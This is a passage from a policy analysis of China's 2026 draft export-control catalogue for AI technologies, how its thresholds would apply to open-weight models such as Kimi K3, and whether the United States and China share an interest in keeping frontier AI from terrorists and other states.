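| Cyber tools | AI-assisted attacks, and malicious code that changes to escape detection, if capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Tools for finding vulnerabilities that meet set benchmarks |
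| Models trained on sensitive data | Models trained on "core data" | Models trained on "important data", with exceptions |
| The most capable models | None | Weights, source code, architecture and other core technology |
| Agents, which carry out tasks by themselves | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Planning, tool use and cooperation between agents, above set thresholds |
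| Detecting fake media | Systems that are at least 95% accurate and address risks from transfers of Chinese network data abroad | Systems that are at least 98% accurate, and techniques for hiding data in images and video |
| Language and voice | None | Voice identification, and translation of Chinese and ethnic minority languages |
| Chips and clusters | None | Some AI and memory chip designs, and technology for running more than 10,000 AI chips together |

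The entry for the most capable models is the most important for the spread of frontier AI. It applies to a model that meets any one of three conditions:

*C* ≥ 10²⁶, or *P* ≥ 2 × 10¹², or *R* ≤ 10.

*C* is the number of floating-point operations, or elementary calculations, used to train the model. *P* is the number of parameters, or weights. *R* is the model's rank in the world at the time of export.

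ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, notes that 10²⁶ operations is the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in the AI Diffusion Rule. No released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth as many, so this condition would have covered nothing at first.

The parameter condition catches more because of the way Chinese companies build their models. They are short of computing power and often use a design called a mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each piece of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each working parameter and each token. Suppose a model has 2.5 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion of them at a time, and trains on 40 trillion tokens. It needs

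6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

or about an eighth of the threshold. If all its parameters worked on every token, it would need 6 × 10²⁶, six times the threshold. The model has well over two trillion parameters in either case. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above that line and expects several companies to cross it with their next releases, though a developer could also keep a model just below it on purpose.

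The ranking condition is the vaguest. A model meets it by ranking in the global top ten for overall performance, specialised ability, number of uses, safety, training efficiency or some other quality. The draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms without naming any, and rankings often disagree. A cheap, popular model might qualify through its number of uses alone. But unlike a fixed number, this condition adjusts as models improve, without anyone revising it. The ministry also promised to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced.

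A separate test covers "important data", the Chinese internet regulator's term for information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. A company that exports a model trained on such data needs a licence even if the data itself never leaves China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions. The first applies if the data is lawfully available to the public. The second applies if the company has taken the necessary security measures and the important data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data, does not substantially improve core research abilities in the field concerned, and does not reappear in the model's answers. A company that qualifies for either exception must still check its model against the three conditions above.

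The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) instead treats important data and two trillion parameters as parts of a single test. The law firms are probably right, since Jincheng Tongda & Neal worked from the annex that lists the entries. The difference matters because, under a single test, a company could freely export a very large model as long as it had avoided important data.

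### Access, installation and publication

The draft controls the transfer of a model, not its use. According to the ministry, a company is not exporting the technology when it serves a restricted model to foreigners through a website, app or API, or when it puts a lightweight version on a phone or computer. A company that installs the model abroad is exporting it, but can get an automatic licence if it keeps the model on its own cloud servers. A company that gives the weights to a foreign customer needs an ordinary licence unless another exception applies.

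The American order of June, by contrast, restricted use. It barred foreigners from sending questions to Mythos even though Anthropic kept the weights. Under the Chinese draft, a foreign criminal could still send questions to a restricted Chinese model unless the company or another law stopped him.

The largest gap in the AI controls is that they don't cover technologies already made public through open-source release or academic papers. The ministry also promised automatic licences and similar conveniences for companies that want to publish an AI technology, and said that in most such cases exporters could proceed as soon as they had reported. A restricted model could therefore stop needing a licence on the day its developer published it.

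Akin notes that the ministry has not released all the details of these conveniences, so officials may keep some way to refuse. Still, the October draft is much milder on this point than the ban on foreign downloads that officials were considering in July. The companies' objections may well have contributed to the change, as the ministry says it listened to the main ones before publishing.

### Kimi K3 under the draft

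Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is an example of how the tests would work on an open-weight model. American agencies accuse Moonshot of training it partly on Claude's outputs.

| Test | What is known about Kimi K3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ training operations | No released Chinese model had reached this by 20 October | Not met |
| At least two trillion parameters | It has more than two trillion | Met |
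| Global top ten | It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks | Probably met on some measure |
| Trained on "important data" | Moonshot has not published its training data | Unknown |

Meeting one condition is enough, so the draft would restrict Kimi K3's core technology. But the public-domain exemption would cover the weights, which anyone can already download. The draft would not recall them or stop a foreign company or a criminal group from using them. Moonshot would need a licence only to export what it has kept private, such as its training code or earlier versions of the weights. It could still serve the model to foreigners over the internet.

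If Moonshot then trained a larger successor, the new weights would be private at first. Publishing them would count as an export, but Moonshot could expect an automatic licence. Once they were online, the exemption would cover them too. Selling the unpublished weights to a single company in Brazil, however, would require an ordinary licence. The draft would therefore make it harder to provide a powerful model to one known foreign customer than to release it to everyone.

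That makes sense if Beijing mainly wants to keep valuable technology from particular buyers without losing the foreign users that open models attract, but much less sense as a way to keep powerful models from terrorists. A Chinese model as good as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities would probably need a licence under the entry for cyber tools. But that entry only restricts exports, so even this model might qualify for automatic permission to publish, unless officials decided it was an attack tool and prohibited its export.

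### The reasons Beijing gave

The ministry gave misuse by non-state actors as a reason for the AI entries. It said that technologies such as the automatic generation of malicious code could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems. If "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained them, in the Straits Times' translation, they could harm national security and the common security of mankind. The ministry's public statement is close to what AsiaOne reported from the May summit.

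But the ministry gave this reason for restricting attack tools, which make up only a few of the 23 entries. The reason hardly explains why China would restrict translation software for minority languages or the design of memory chips. According to ChinaTalk, some entries mainly protect intellectual property, including those on frontier models and chips, and others mainly protect state security, including those on cyber tools and minority languages. ChinaTalk adds that Xi Jinping does not separate the two purposes and said in a 2020 speech that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

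Chinese commentators also cited both proliferation and competition as reasons for the controls. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, the researcher Zhao Qiuyan called the AI entries a new measure "to prevent technology proliferation". The economist Cui Fan stressed competition, complaining that certain countries were restricting China's research while forcing it to transfer technology. He said the catalogue would keep others from "cherry-picking" China's advances. The ministry said the revision was routine and did not target any country.

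The ministry also said China would go on supplying friendly states. It promised to help countries of the global South build up their AI and to make technology exports easier between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization when the exports were for training, sharing technology or writing common rules. The NPT's sponsors similarly promised peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. In its statement, the ministry did not ask recipients for a comparable promise.

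China's proposed AI export controls worried some third parties. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, wrote that Indian businesses using DeepSeek and Alibaba models could face uncertainty about future releases and about running the models on their own machines.

### Registration, and the status of the draft

The October announcement immediately required exporters to register with the ministry before exporting any of the forty technologies, and to register exports already under way. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. It covers selling a technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad, and transferring ownership or control of it to a foreign company. ChinaTalk connects the last of these to Manus, which had moved to Singapore before Meta tried to buy it.

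Registration lets officials see who is exporting what before they settle the final rules, but it is not permission to export. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision that came with such a requirement. The form has a space for exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases.

The requirement did not stop such releases in its first week. On 22 October a social media account of the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Beijing had good reason to publicise two smooth cases, so they are little evidence of how it would treat a model that frightened it. Companies also had reason to hurry, since anything they published before the final rules would already be public.

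The comment period ended on 15 November, and Beijing does not seem to have issued a final catalogue by late that month. The law firms' analyses, published on 17 and 20 November, still describe a draft, though the lawyers seem to have written both before the deadline. If the catalogue is still a draft, no Chinese company yet needs a licence under the new AI entries, and officials can still change the thresholds or the treatment of open models.

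### The talks from September to November

While Chinese officials were preparing the catalogue, the two governments arranged to talk regularly. After Trump and Xi met in September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement of 26 September, Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). In the American account, both sides agreed to the term "super intelligence", but Reuters reported only that Beijing valued Washington's use of it.

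Both governments acknowledged the dialogue in writing, although they used different names for it. In August 1967 the American and Soviet delegations had also submitted separate documents, but the wording was identical. The September announcements committed the two governments to talk, but not to withhold models from anyone.

An incident channel could still be useful against third parties. One government could use it to warn the other about a criminal group with a dangerous model, much as Brezhnev warned Carter about the South African test site in 1977. Either government could equally use it to report an accident in an American or Chinese laboratory, which would have nothing to do with proliferation.

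In November Trump and Xi met again in China, where Trump also spoke at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reports that the two leaders agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's only source is what Bessent, an American official, told CNBC, and the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

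If Bessent described it correctly, it limits what the two armed forces may do with AI and does not concern third parties. It is also very loose, because a person may be "involved" by approving each strike or only by switching on a system that then chooses its own targets. The two governments could interpret the word as differently as Washington and Moscow interpreted "control" in the Irish resolution of 1961. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, welcomed the idea but told VOA that the limits must state clearly which decisions humans have to make. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war.

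Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which left little room for more formal rules, although he also said that the technology had some bad elements and needed watching. VOA's report does not mention a session of the dialogue set up in September, and it is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place.

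## Do the United States and China share an interest in limiting diffusion?

By the autumn of 2026, officials in both Washington and Beijing had said that they wanted to keep the most powerful AI models from terrorists and criminals. Saying so required them to give up little. The spread of AI to new users and countries, which researchers call diffusion, also brings each government customers and influence, so the two share an interest in limiting it only where each has more to fear from it than to gain.

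### The case that they do

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that the spread of AI with the skills of hackers and virologists "would lower barriers for rogue actors to cause catastrophe". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI. They propose that great powers keep competing but deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The powers would also practise non-proliferation towards rogue actors by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. The paper compares this arrangement to the NPT, whose sponsors also kept deterring each other.

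Rogue actors in this sense include small pariah states as well as terrorists. Washington would readily count North Korea as one, but North Korea is China's ally. The two governments could therefore agree to keep frontier AI from rogue actors and still disagree about who qualifies.

Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by participants, Chan argues that the two countries can act because they have nearly all of the best models and the most powerful computing clusters. He thinks they also have reason to act, since an AI-assisted attack on a bank or a power company could hit either of them. He proposes common safety guidelines, so that someone refused by an American model can't turn to a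 laxer Chinese one, or the reverse. He also wants the two governments to share information about people who try to misuse models, and to set up an emergency line in case a group attacks one country and makes the attack look like the other's work.

Chinese participants mostly agree. Zheng Lefeng writes in the same set of essays that the aim is to restrict dangerous groups' access to the riskiest capabilities, not to constrain either country's own AI development. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua says that small groups could gain biological capabilities that once required a state laboratory, and that neither country would benefit from this. She has found that many experts on both sides share these worries. This is evidence of a shared interest, but people who regularly attend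 meetings between the two sides are more likely than most officials to believe in cooperation. Goldsmith, a governance specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, also argues that both countries have an interest in managing the biological risks of open-weight models.

### Where the experts disagree

Chan's guidelines would work for a model that a company runs on its own servers, but they would do much less for an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Xiao makes this point in Tsinghua's *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a report on misuse of AI by non-state actors. To keep a dangerous open model from terrorists, a government would have to restrict everyone's access to it, and the Chinese authors disagree with each other about this.

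Xiao favours graded release, in which companies could publish general reasoning and programming abilities but would restrict models shown to be capable of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Her colleague Sun Chenghao goes further in the Tsinghua report. He wants multilateral export controls on highly capable models and key equipment, and wants cloud companies to check customers who train large models. He cites the American AI Diffusion Rule as an example. He concedes that such controls mostly serve technological competition, but thinks they also keep powerful models from unidentified users. Qi Haotian opposes broad limits on the diffusion of capabilities because they could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. He would concentrate on particular uses, such as attacks on hospitals or the design of pathogens.

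The United States and China also lack an agreed definition of a non-state actor. In the Tsinghua report, Li Qiang uses the term in its broadest sense, including companies, universities and non-governmental organisations as well as armed groups and hackers. Among the threats he lists are attempts to use AI to split a country. Washington would be very unlikely to help Beijing keep AI from an exiled Uyghur organisation. Qi's approach avoids some of this problem, because two governments can agree that nobody should design a pathogen even if they disagree about who is a terrorist.

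Xiao reports a related disagreement over whether to judge risk by a user's intentions or by the effects on society as a whole. She also objects to the recent shift in Britain and the United States from AI "safety" to AI "security". She thinks it draws the subject into national rivalry and so makes cooperation harder.

The American doubts are mostly practical. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports Chan's proposals but notes that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive buildings that help arms inspectors. Zheng doubts that the nuclear system can be a model, because it relied on control of scarce materials, on governments that policed their own companies and on a general agreement that nuclear terrorism was intolerable. AI is cheap, commercial and easy to copy, so he thinks cooperation between the two countries is necessary but far from sufficient.

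### The case that they do not

Chinese companies have good reasons to give their models away. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent as much computing power as the United States. A company without enough chips to serve millions of customers can let them run the model on their own machines. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's online service, so the company had to publish its models to enter the market. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from a Bank of Finland research institute, says that Chinese developers keep models open to gain users.

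Chinese open models have been widely adopted. Cheung and Wang report that their downloads overtook those of American open models in 2025, and that developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) expected the adoption of Chinese open models to change which countries' technology people around the world rely on.

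The Chinese government also benefits from open releases. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and promises to help developing countries close the "intelligence gap". Access to models is the organization's main attraction. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that take the models to accept China's technical standards too, and calls this "using technology to carry rules". A ban on open releases would break the promise that led many of these countries to join.

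Washington wants much the same thing for American AI. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which told the Commerce Department to support exports of complete packages of chips, models and applications. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that his AI Action Plan that month credited open models with "geostrategic value". An article in Just Security, an American policy journal, argues that it matters most whether the United States remains the central platform for AI worldwide, and that shutting down American open models would not help. Lawfare, another American policy journal, reports that more than 230 companies and organisations, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, have warned the government against broad restrictions on open models.

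Even if both governments disliked diffusion, the United States would lose more from it than China because it has more of a lead to protect. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for their Chinese counterparts. A free model nearly as good as theirs makes it harder for the American companies to earn that money back and gives every rival a better starting point. In the 1960s, by contrast, both superpowers were far ahead of everyone else in nuclear weapons.

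China may become more interested in limiting diffusion as it catches up. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, expects Beijing to find it harder to reconcile openness with security as Chinese models approach the frontier, because open releases would then spread powerful capabilities beyond its control. If so, Chinese developers will probably start keeping their best models closed. The evidence so far is mixed. ByteDance has kept its main models closed, while Alibaba withheld the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 but went back to publishing the weights of its largest models with Qwen 3.8.

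### How much the two powers still control

People in Silicon Valley usually say the best Chinese open models are about six months behind the best American ones, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). This estimate is impressionistic, and the gap varies by task. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat every rival on one leaderboard for website programming, but a joint American and British government assessment that month rated its offensive hacking abilities as significantly behind. Liang estimated that China's shortage of computing power put it two years behind.

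For non-proliferation, open models' lag behind closed models in hacking and biology matters more than their lag in general ability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open models trailed by six months in hacking, anyone could have downloaded a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview by about October, and banks would have had until then to fix the flaws it exposed. The assessment of Kimi K3 suggests that they had longer. Governments could measure this lag by running the same dangerous-capability tests on each new closed and open model and publishing the dates on which open models reached each level.

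Neither country can recall published weights, so a restriction has to come before publication, when people outside the company have had little chance to find out what the model can do.

The United States and China have more control over the next model, because their companies build nearly all of the leading ones. Companies elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, also build models and publish their weights. If one of them came within a few months of the frontier, Washington and Beijing could no longer limit open models by themselves, much as Washington and Moscow could not stop France from selling nuclear plants in the 1970s.

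### Three kinds of recipient

The Cold War cases suggested five conditions for rivals to cooperate in keeping a technology from spreading to others. Whether AI meets them depends a good deal on who would receive it.

| Condition | Terrorists and criminals | Allies of one power | Unaligned states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new holder harms both | Yes, though perhaps not equally | Rarely | Rarely |
| Neither gains by supplying it | True of direct supply but not of open releases | No | No |
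| The two control the supply | Mostly, for future models only | Mostly | Mostly, but they compete for buyers |
| Each can see a breach in time | A release at once, a theft perhaps never | Often, though private deals are harder to see | Often, though private deals are harder to see |
| The rivalry stays as it was | Yes if they only guard secret weights, no if China must end open releases | No | No |

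Keeping frontier AI from terrorists and criminals comes closest to meeting the conditions. Neither government wants to arm these groups, and both could order their companies to protect unpublished weights without costing them customers. But these groups don't need to steal weights if they can download a similar model for free. An agreement against theft would be most useful for protecting American models that are more capable than the open ones, and China has less to gain from protecting those.

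The United States and China are much less likely to share an interest in keeping frontier AI from allied states. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to about 150 organisations in 15 countries so that they could repair their software. MacCarthy and Schonander report that none was Chinese and that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese research institute's request for access. Washington benefits when its allies have better defences, but Beijing may see this as a disadvantage. Washington has some reason not to give an ally the weights, because a foreign intelligence service might steal them there, but it can address that risk by selling access instead. If it began refusing allies models that it freely allowed American companies to use, and cited the allies' own conduct as the reason, that would be a sign that it was worried about the allies themselves having such models.

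The competition for unaligned states resembles the early trade in reactors, when India could play the superpowers off against each other. Governments in Africa or South-East Asia can download a Chinese model if they find American terms too strict, or buy from an American company if they distrust China. A joint refusal to supply even one country would help show a shared interest here, but there is no public example. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao also criticises higher barriers to entry in the name of national security, because they could stifle AI development around the world.

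### When holding back pays

The numbers used earlier for arming an ally can be adapted to an open-weight release. Suppose each power has a new model it could publish. A power that publishes gains 2 in users and influence, and its rival loses 1 in business. Criminals and terrorists can then use the model, and their misuse harms each country by *h*. If the rival also publishes an equally capable model, the extra misuse harms each country by only *h*/4, because the criminals and terrorists already had a model about as good.

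| What the two powers do | Result for one of them | *h* = 1 | *h* = 4 | *h* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither publishes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this power publishes | 2 − *h* | 1 | −2 | −8 |
| Only the rival publishes | −1 − *h* | −2 | −5 | −11 |
| Both publish | 1 − 5*h*/4 | −0.25 | −4 | −11.5 |

If *h* is 1, each power does better by publishing whatever the other does, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma again. Repetition could help, since there is a new generation of models every few months. A power that breaks an understanding gains 1 now and loses 0.25 in every later generation, so holding back pays if

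0.25 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.8,

where δ is now the discount factor from one generation of models to the next.

If *h* is 4, each power holds back as long as the other does, but publishes if the other publishes. They then need to reassure each other but don't need to pay each other. A power holds back after its rival has published only if *h* is above 8. In general, if publishing gains a power *m* and the second release adds a fraction *a* of the first one's harm, a power does better to hold back when *h* > *m* if nobody has published, and when *h* > *m*/*a* if its rival has.

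The second threshold also applies if a company in a third country publishes first. Once a French or Indian company had published an equally good model, the misuse would have to be four times as harmful for it to make sense for Washington or Beijing to hold back. Their interest in restraint therefore depends heavily on how many others can build such models, even if the danger from each model stays the same.

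The example's weakest assumption is that both countries face the same choice. The leading American developers already keep their best models closed because they sell access to them and would lose money by publishing. In practice, China decides whether to publish while the United States holds back, and it has reason to stop only if it expects more than 2 in harm to itself, however much the United States loses. With *h* at 1, China gains 1 by publishing and the United States loses 2. Washington could offer China something worth between 1 and 2 to hold back, and both would be better off.

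Chips are the obvious thing for the United States to offer China in exchange for limits on open models. MacCarthy and Schonander say that Washington should not even consider that exchange, and they warn that Beijing would see pressure on its open models as a way to hold back Chinese AI in the name of safety. They prefer "parallel" action, in which the two sides exchange information and each takes the precautions it would want to take anyway. Parallel action would be enough if *h* were above 8, and probably if it were 4, but not if it were 1. When Trump approved sales of the H200 chip to China in December 2025, he asked for a fee but, as far as is known, no limit on open models.

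Nobody knows what *h* is. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for China's security, because most people lack the computing power to use a large model at a threatening scale, and the United States already has better ones. Webster adds that, besides a model, a group needs skills and a motive to attack China. These are good reasons to think the harm from current models is modest, but they are weaker for later models, since a criminal group can rent computers by the hour and may not need to run a model at full speed. Records of real attacks would show whether open models had helped groups that could not otherwise have succeeded. That evidence was thin in 2026, and Sun describes terrorists' use of language models as scattered and experimental.

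### Who would play West Germany's part?

In the 1960s both superpowers feared a West German bomb. West Germany was also a state, which could sign a treaty and admit inspectors.

Japan is the closest parallel to West Germany today. It is a rich American ally near China, where memories of Japan's invasion are still bitter. Beijing would dislike a strong Japanese military AI, but Washington would probably welcome one. A Japanese model would not obviously drag the United States into a war the way a West German bomb might have. Taiwan is a weaker parallel, because the United States depends on its chip factories and Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. O'Hanlon ends his essay by urging China and Taiwan to find some form of coexistence, because he doubts that precautions against misuse will work while the great powers prepare to use their technologies against one another.

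North Korea looks more like China did in the late 1950s, an ally that its patron can't fully control. Washington would want to keep frontier AI from it. Beijing might come to agree if North Korean hackers used a Chinese model against Chinese banks, but so far it has not publicly named North Korea as a reason for limiting AI exports. If Beijing denied North Korea a model that it sold to others, that would be better evidence of a shared fear than a joint statement.

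Both governments also worry about an AI system escaping human control, which Xi warned of in his speech in Shanghai in July. But withholding models from other countries would do little to prevent this if such a system first appeared in an American or Chinese laboratory. To address that danger, the two countries would have to limit their own AI work.

No state, then, is currently in the position West Germany was in. Both governments fear terrorists and criminals, but such groups can't sign an agreement, so any agreement would have to bind the American and Chinese companies that make the models. Binding their own companies might at least soften the charge of condominium that the NPT's sponsors faced in 1968. In Xiao and colleagues, Sun denies that cooperation on AI would create a "G2", a world run by two powers, but this would be easier to believe if the two countries restrained their own companies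 first.

### Safety or leverage?

The best evidence of Beijing's motives is its October draft catalogue, which would restrict private transfers of advanced models but leave them easy to publish.

Two months earlier Webster had argued that Beijing had not made up its mind. In the July speech Xi encouraged open source, then called for security and control in his next point, but many foreign readers noticed only the first part. Webster thinks the government will tolerate open models until an event leads it to decide that the risk is too high. He thinks that event is more likely to be a cyberattack, or proof that a model had helped make a pathogen, than a political one, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely enough to catch dissidents who use AI. Since China is behind, its officials may also expect the Americans to run into any new danger first, giving China time to stop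 its next release.

Others see a clearer purpose. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from a hawkish Washington research institute, took the July consultations as a sign of growing concern about what Chinese models could do in cyberattacks. The Ministry of Commerce gave a similar reason in October. By contrast, ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls the catalogue "a toolbox of weaponizable dependencies", because recent additions have mostly been technologies for which the rest of the world relies on China, such as rare-earth processing. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reads the draft as a reminder that Beijing can cut off the supply. The Straits Times notes that China added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok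 unless an American company bought its American business.

Beijing has already used the catalogue for leverage, in the TikTok case, but open weights are poorly suited to this. A factory that uses Chinese magnets must keep buying them, while a company that has downloaded a Chinese model can run it indefinitely. This is one reason Chinese scholars want their government and army to hold the weights of the models they use. Beijing could only threaten to withhold the next model, and that threat is serious only if the old one soon becomes obsolete and nobody else offers a replacement.

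The safety reading does not easily explain the draft's leniency towards publication, which would do little to keep a powerful model from criminals. Webster's account fits the draft better, because officials would gain the power to review exports without yet stopping open releases. But the account would also fit almost any policy between a complete ban and complete freedom, so the draft is only weak evidence for it.

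The final catalogue and the first decisions under it should give better evidence of whether Beijing is seeking safety or leverage. Huang Li, a Chinese researcher with state funding, has proposed forbidding the publication of any model that could help make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in software. If Beijing adopted such a ban and blocked a Chinese model under it, while allowing equally large but less dangerous ones, that would strongly support the safety explanation. If it refused licences to companies from countries with which it was in dispute, but granted them to friendly countries for the same model, leverage would be the better explanation. Washington could likewise show that it cared about misuse, and not only about China's progress, by applying the same rule to American and Chinese open models.
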